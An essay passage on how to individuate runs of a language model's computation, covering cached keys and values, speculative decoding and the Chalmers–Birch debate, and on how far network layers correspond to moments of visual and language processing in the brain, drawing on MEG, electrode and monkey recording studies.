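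### Cases where the passes are hard to count

If each token is a separate run, it should be possible to count the runs. But they can be hard to count, because the number of times the software calls the model can differ from the number of tokens. One call may be enough for a 1,000-token prompt. That call produces a distribution after every token of the prompt, and the software discards all but the last distribution.

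A better way to identify a run is by its product, as the computation that leads to one distribution, but runs then overlap. In the grid with three layers, the final vector at token 4 depends on 9 cells, including its own, and the final vector at token 5 depends on 11. They share 8 cells, which the machine computes only once. One can count those 8 cells in both runs or treat them as part of the set-up for the second run, which then adds only 3 new cells. Treating them as set-up fits the mechanists' practice better, as it does for the stored keys and values.

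Speculative decoding separates calls from tokens in the other direction, since one call to the large model can yield several tokens. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and the large model's distributions support the first three. The software keeps those three and replaces the fourth with a token based on the large model's distribution, so one pass of the large model has yielded four tokens. The method resembles the parallel solvers described earlier, which also start from guesses and check them together.

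A rule for accepting the small model's drafts preserves the large model's probabilities. Suppose the large model gives "Austin" 60% and "Dallas" 40%, while the small model gives them 80% and 20%. The software always accepts a draft of "Dallas", but it accepts "Austin" only three-quarters of the time and otherwise replaces it with "Dallas". "Austin" therefore appears 60% of the time (three-quarters of 80%), just as it would if the large model were used alone.

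Whether speculative decoding changes the mechanism therefore depends on whether we are explaining one distribution or the whole answer. The explanation of one distribution stays the same, since the large model computes it from the same text with the same weights. But the mechanism that produces the whole answer now includes a second model, some discarded work and a different amount of time, so the explanation of how that answer came about changes.

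A different problem arises when a user asks a question on Monday and a follow-up on Thursday. By then the server has probably discarded the cache, and another machine rebuilds it from the text. If a process counted as one run only when the cache was kept, whether this was one run or two would depend on how much memory the company had free that week, even though the replies would be the same either way. The pause doesn't settle the question either, because a forward pass gives the same result however long the machine waits before starting it.

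Other features of the case are better reasons to count a new run on Thursday. Monday's answer had already reached its end-of-text token, and the follow-up comes from outside the mechanism. The company may also have replaced the model with a newer version since Monday. A model with different weights would then be continuing the same text, and by Machamer and colleagues' criteria it would be a different mechanism.

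### What Chalmers and Birch disagree about

Philosophers have asked a related question about what a person is talking to in such a conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists candidates including the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, and a thread. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues for virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. A thread can pass from one machine to another. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* discusses Chalmers's similar example of an online shopping cart, which shoppers treat as one cart even though it runs on hardware in many places.

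Jonathan Birch regards the persisting interlocutor as an illusion. Separate processing events, possibly in different data centres, produce the successive replies, and he thinks users mistake them for one continuing partner. Chalmers and Birch roughly agree on the facts about the hardware, but Chalmers groups the events by the memory that connects them, which gives a unit larger than one answer, while Birch gives more weight to the separate events.

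Their disagreement is about what persists, so it has limited bearing on where a run of a mechanism begins and ends. A heart persists for decades, but a physiologist can treat each beat as a run. Chalmers could therefore be right about threads even if every token is a separate run, and someone who agrees with Birch could still explain a couplet as one run across many processing events. The examples of the cart and the thread do show, however, that a change of hardware is a poor reason to divide a process.

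### A rule for choosing

What one wants to explain can settle the choice. One can test this by holding fixed all the text that exists just before the last token in question. If everything that needs explaining is still there, a single pass is the right unit, and the stored results from earlier tokens belong to its set-up. Otherwise, the run has to start early enough to include the passes that produced the missing part.

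For example, someone may want to know why "rabbit" has a high probability after "His hunger was like a starving". One pass is enough here, because holding those words fixed doesn't change the question. Someone else may want to know why the model wrote a comparison with a starving animal. The words are now part of what needs explaining, so the run has to cover the whole line, starting at the line break, where the "rabbit" features first appear. Similarly, an explanation of why an answer took four seconds has to cover the whole answer and the software that picks the tokens.

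Whether the early layers finish before the late layers start depends on what counts as one run. If a run is the pass for one new token, they do on any machine that runs the layers in order. They don't if a run is the whole answer, because in a 32-layer model that writes 200 tokens, layer 1 runs 199 more times after layer 32 first finishes.

Other sentences are true only of the longer run. "The model represents 'rabbit' before it writes 'like'" is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku's second line as a whole. But no single pass contains both events in that order, because the pass that leads to "like" begins after the line break, with the "rabbit" features already in its set-up.

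## Checking the comparison with processing time in the brain

People who explain a network in stages often compare it to vision, where early parts of the visual system detect edges and later parts recognize objects. The brain is a useful check on such explanations because researchers can show someone a picture and measure the order, rate and duration of activity across brain areas. A forward pass also has an order, since each layer depends on earlier ones, but how long it takes depends on the chip. If depth behaves like time, the order of a network's layers should at least match the order of events in the brain.

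### The first 150 milliseconds

Visual signals travel from the eye, through a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. They then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where the pattern of activity distinguishes one object from another. Researchers call this route the ventral stream. According to *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (Liao and Poggio, 2016), the route has about half a dozen areas, and activity takes roughly 10 milliseconds to get from one to the next.

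In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people to decide whether each contained an animal. The typical response took about 445 milliseconds, including the time needed to move, but electrical signals at the scalp differed between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) found that three weeks of practice with a set of photographs did not speed up categorization, and that people categorized new scenes just as fast as familiar ones.

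Useful information about an object reaches IT cortex about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears, so only about 50 milliseconds remain for anything else. Many researchers therefore concluded that a single passage up the hierarchy is enough for rapid recognition. *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (Lamme and Roelfsema, 2000) calls this first passage the *feedforward sweep*. In *recurrent processing*, connections within an area and feedback from higher areas change the activity of neurons that are already responding. Lamme and Roelfsema proposed that the sweep can quickly group familiar combinations of features, but probably can't produce visual awareness without recurrent processing.

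One area can therefore take part in recognition more than once. *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001) reports that when a monkey failed to see a stimulus, late V1 activity, more than 100 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, was suppressed. A model that represents V1 as a single layer, used once, leaves out this late activity.

The 150-millisecond result limits the number of feedback loops but doesn't rule them out. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* points out that feedback can affect the next lower area within 10 milliseconds. Recurrent processing low in the hierarchy can therefore begin before the sweep reaches the top.

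### Matching layers to moments in vision

A layer's activations and a brain's magnetic field have no units in common, so researchers usually compare patterns of similarity. Suppose a layer responds similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a car. If brain activity at 150 milliseconds shows the same pattern, the layer matches the brain at that moment.

Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, did this with 118 photographs, which make 6,903 pairs. For each pair, they measured how differently each layer of an eight-layer image classifier responded to the two pictures. They also used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record the magnetic fields around the heads of 15 people, and measured how differently the brain responded to the two pictures at every millisecond. Then they looked for the moment when each layer's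 differences best matched the brain's.

The best matches came between about 100 and 160 milliseconds, and later layers tended to match later activity. The rank correlation between layer number and delay was a modest 0.35. It came entirely from the last four layers, since the first four showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction.

Cichy and colleagues then repeated the comparison with four other networks of the same design.

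| What the network learned from | Correlation between layer number and delay |
|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | 0.35 |
| Photographs of scenes | 0.44 |
| Photographs of objects with random labels | −0.01 |
| Images of noise | −0.04 |
| Nothing (random weights) | −0.60 |

All five networks have eight layers with the same dependency order. In the untrained network, layer 8 still depends on the output of layer 7, but the later layers matched *earlier* brain activity. The correlation therefore depends on what the layers represent, not just on the network's wiring. A positive correlation is more informative as a result, because it required training on a realistic task.

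However, the match doesn't hold everywhere in the brain. Greene and Hansen (2018), in *Shared spatiotemporal category representations in biological and artificial deep neural networks*, compared a network with scalp recordings of people looking at scenes. Early layers best explained the first 200 milliseconds at every electrode, as expected, but at most electrodes they also best explained the later activity. Late layers explained the later activity better only at electrodes over the right rear of the head. A study that reported only those electrodes would make the match look much more general than it is.

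### Matching layers to moments in language

The most detailed evidence for language comes from *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025). Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Goldstein and colleagues ran the text through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and took the vector for each word from every layer. They used these vectors to predict the activity at each electrode, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after, and recorded the delay at which each layer's predictions were best.

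The table shows the results for words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly. The areas are listed roughly from early to late in speech processing, although the last two don't form a strict sequence.

| Brain area | Electrodes | Rank correlation between layer number and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 |
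| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 |

Goldstein and colleagues replicated the pattern with Llama 2. They also tested a simpler explanation, that early layers represent the previous word, late layers represent the current one, and the layers between them only mix the two. They generated 10,000 sets of 46 artificial intermediate layers by blending the first layer with the last. The real layers gave a significantly stronger relationship, so their particular contents matter. A hand-built hierarchy of sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning did not reproduce the order of delays.

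These correlations are much higher than the 0.35 for vision, but they are easy to overinterpret. Neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL have very similar vectors because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the time between peaks. It equals 1 whether each layer peaks one millisecond or ten milliseconds after the previous one.

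The spacing differed between areas. In the temporal pole, layer 1 fitted best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after, a spacing of roughly 11 milliseconds per layer. The spread was significantly smaller in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, and the earliest area showed no clear sequence. The same 48 layers correspond to different durations in different areas, so there is no general conversion from layers to milliseconds.

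The early peak for layer 1 also shows that the best-fitting moment need not be when the brain computes something, since nobody can process the sound of a word before hearing it. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the listener may be predicting the word, or that the signal may still reflect earlier context, which the model's vectors also contain. Late peaks have a similar problem. A listener hears a word gradually while the model receives all of it at once, so some of the delay may come from waiting for the rest of the word.

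The podcast averaged about 360 milliseconds per word. If we took the temporal pole's figures literally, layer 1 for the next word would peak about 260 milliseconds after the current word began, well before layer 48 peaked for the current word. This is like the diagonal schedule in the grid of layers and tokens, where a machine starts the next token before finishing the current one. A moment can therefore be matched to a layer only with respect to a particular word.

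A match in order also does not show how the brain produces the sequence. Goldstein and colleagues found the sequence within single brain areas, so they suggest that an area may work more like a recurrent network, which carries out successive steps over time. In that case, the 48 layers would correspond to one part acting repeatedly. The review *Linguistics and human brain* describes a continuing debate over whether language models share the brain's hierarchical computation or only reproduce similar behaviour.

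### Images that take longer to recognize

If recognition needed only the feedforward sweep, a feedforward network should be able to explain brain activity at every moment. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, tested this with images that monkeys and people recognize easily but AlexNet, an eight-layer network, does not. Out of 1,320 images, they found 266 such "challenge" images and 149 "control" images that AlexNet recognized about as well as the monkeys did.

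They recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys. For each type of object and each 10-millisecond window, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the activity. They then noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys on each image. This took 115 milliseconds for the typical control image and 145 for the typical challenge image.

Activity in IT began at almost exactly the same time for both groups, so a slow start doesn't explain the difference. It remained when Kar and colleagues equalized basic image properties, and when the monkeys looked at the pictures without a task. At 10 to 15 milliseconds per step, an extra 30 milliseconds would allow two or three more steps between areas.

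AlexNet also became a worse model of IT over time. It explained 44% of the explainable variation in the responses at 90 to 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% later, when solutions to many challenge images were emerging. So a single layer can describe an area reasonably well at one moment and poorly 60 milliseconds later.

Kar and colleagues also used backward masking, in which a meaningless pattern follows the picture. Researchers often assume that the mask disrupts recurrent processing but spares the initial sweep. The mask impaired recognition more for challenge images than for control images when the picture was shown for between 34 and 167 milliseconds. At 267 milliseconds, this difference disappeared.

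That assumption about masking may be too simple, because masking doesn't necessarily leave the feedforward sweep intact. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* found that when people saw pictures in very rapid succession, shorter viewing times made the initial response peak earlier, a sign that the following pictures had cut it short. Information about the object's category then emerged later. The paper plausibly attributes this delay to recurrent activity making up for the weaker initial signal.

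In a follow-up described in Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, Kar and DiCarlo tested the role of feedback more directly. They temporarily inactivated part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a possible source of feedback outside the ventral stream. Recognition suffered more for late-solved images, and the information in IT got worse only for these images. IT activity also became more like that of a feedforward network. The mechanism for recognizing late-solved images therefore includes a part that a diagram of the ventral stream would omit.

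### A category that appears in reverse order

Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, used MEG to follow several areas of the human brain at once. Fifteen people looked at 92 pictures of faces, bodies, animals and other objects. Simple visual features appeared in the early areas about 40 milliseconds after the picture and peaked at about 100. The distinction between faces and other things peaked at about 130 milliseconds.

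The distinction between animate and inanimate things, by contrast, peaked in high-level areas at about 160 milliseconds and had vanished by 200. It then appeared in intermediate areas, where it peaked at about 260 milliseconds, and returned more weakly in the high-level areas. The picture was still on the screen throughout. In a feedforward network, a distinction can appear in a late layer without being obvious in an earlier one, but it can't move back from a later layer to an earlier one.

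Kietzmann and colleagues also checked whether past activity in one area helped to predict later activity in another, and found that it did in both directions. The upward influence emerged at about 70 milliseconds, while the downward influence peaked at about 110 milliseconds or later, depending on the areas. A third area that drives both could create the appearance of influence, and this analysis did not include one, but a shared input could not easily create that appearance in both directions.

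They then trained networks to reproduce the recordings and tested them on held-back pictures and recordings. The feedforward networks could build up their activity over time, so they weren't at a disadvantage just for being static. The recurrent networks also had connections within layers and from higher layers to lower ones. Each figure below is the correlation between model and brain in how strongly an area distinguishes the pictures, on average, over time.

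| Area | Feedforward, with activity that builds up | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| High-level | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The two kinds of network had about the same number of parameters, but the recurrent ones could run more steps in sequence by reusing their layers. Their advantage might therefore come from extra serial depth, in which case a deeper feedforward network could perhaps do as well.

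### Whether extra layers can replace recurrence

When Liao and Poggio wrote, residual networks for images had as many as 1,202 layers. If each layer stood for a brain area and took 10 milliseconds, recognizing a picture would take 12 seconds. They proposed that such networks work well because their many layers imitate a few brain areas that act repeatedly, which would make the stack of layers in effect an unrolled loop.

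They tested the idea on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. Residual networks kept most of their accuracy when their layers had to share weights. A recurrent network with two areas, shared weights and fewer parameters did better than residual networks without shared weights. Accuracy also rose as the recurrent network ran for more steps. These results show that repeated processing can replace many layers on an easy task, but the link to the cortex was a conjecture because the tests included no brain data.

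Kar and colleagues' recordings give the conjecture some support. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late IT responses about 6 percentage points better than eight-layer ones. The monkeys' IT cortex took even longer to solve the images that these deeper networks still got wrong. A recurrent network with only four areas also predicted the late responses better than the eight-layer networks did. Its first two passes fitted early activity better, and its third and fourth fitted late activity better. Extra layers and extra passes seem partly interchangeable for predicting a response.

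A recurrent network and its unrolled version aren't interchangeable as explanations. In *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept that any recurrent network that runs for a finite time can be unrolled. But they argue that recurrence still matters, partly because it fits a long computation into limited hardware and lets the amount of computation vary. A brain can't grow a new copy of V4 for each extra step. Separating an object from a cluttered background, for example, might take extra layers in a network and feedback to existing areas in a brain, so the two could reach the same answer through different parts and activities.

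*Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2020) compares a recurrent network with its unrolled counterpart. The recurrent network stopped when its uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its output, fell below a threshold. With two possible answers, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 1 bit, 90% and 10% give 0.47 bits, and 99% and 1% give 0.08 bits. A threshold of 0.5 bits would let the network stop at 90% and 10%, while a threshold of 0.1 bits would make it continue. The network therefore took longer on difficult images, and lowering the threshold made it slower but more accurate.

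The unrolled version ran the same number of steps in the same dependency order and could stop at intermediate points. But it had separate weights for every step, which raised the number of parameters from 28.9 million to 212.7 million. Spoerer and colleagues compared both the unrolled and the recurrent network with the reaction times of 20 people who sorted 96 pictures into animate and inanimate. The unrolled network was better at recognizing objects, but the recurrent one was better at predicting which pictures took people longer to sort.

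This is the best evidence here that a matching dependency order can still leave something out. The two networks differed in whether the same weights acted at every step, and that difference affected how well they predicted human timing. But the advantage of recurrence may not come entirely from what the network learned. None of the feedforward networks did significantly better than a recurrent network with random weights, after researchers had fitted an output step and a threshold to it. No model predicted one person's reaction times as well as the average of the other people did.

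More recent human evidence makes it clearer when recurrence acts. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combines masking with scalp recordings and brain scans. It finds effects of recurrence at about 100 milliseconds in early visual cortex, and at about 175 and 300 milliseconds in a higher area that responds to objects. In that higher area, recurrence shifted the response from features of medium complexity towards more complex ones. A feedforward network makes this kind of change between layers, but here it happened within one area.

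Researchers still disagree about how much ordinary recognition depends on recurrence. *Beyond core object recognition* cites several kinds of evidence that a single sweep is largely enough to recognize clearly visible objects, but holds that partly hidden objects need further processing. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* also calls recognition fast and largely bottom-up, but holds that the ventral stream is better understood as a highly recurrent network. Some of Kar and colleagues' challenge images showed objects that were neither hidden nor in clutter, so the need for recurrence may be more common than *Beyond core object recognition* implies. Jozwik and colleagues (2023) note that recurrent models improve on feedforward ones, but that deep networks in general still leave much of the brain's response unexplained.

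### How far a layer can stand for a moment

Recordings from a particular brain area can justify saying that activity there 200 milliseconds after a word begins resembles layer 30 more than layer 5. Such a match can also suggest what to look for at that moment. But because the match is between contents, we can't infer from it that the brain reached those contents by the same steps or passed through 29 earlier stages.

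Durations can't be derived from the number of layers in a model, so they need separate evidence. Kietzmann and colleagues set a delay of 10 milliseconds between areas in their models, while Liao and Poggio estimated 20 to 50 milliseconds for a step in theirs. Both figures are assumptions about how to connect a model to the brain.

If we identify a layer with a moment, we also can't identify it with a part. V1 at 50 milliseconds and V1 at 150 milliseconds are the same part at different stages, so a feedforward model needs two layers to represent them. If we call those layers two areas, we add a part the brain doesn't have. If we call them two moments, we have to explain why their weights differ, since the connections in V1 can't all have changed in a tenth of a second.

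An intervention can help test whether a proposed correspondence is more than a resemblance. If a late layer corresponds to V1's activity after feedback arrives, blocking the feedback should make V1's late activity less similar to that layer and leave its early activity mostly unchanged. If blocking the feedback changes nothing, the layer and the late activity may still be similar, but feedback did not produce the similarity.
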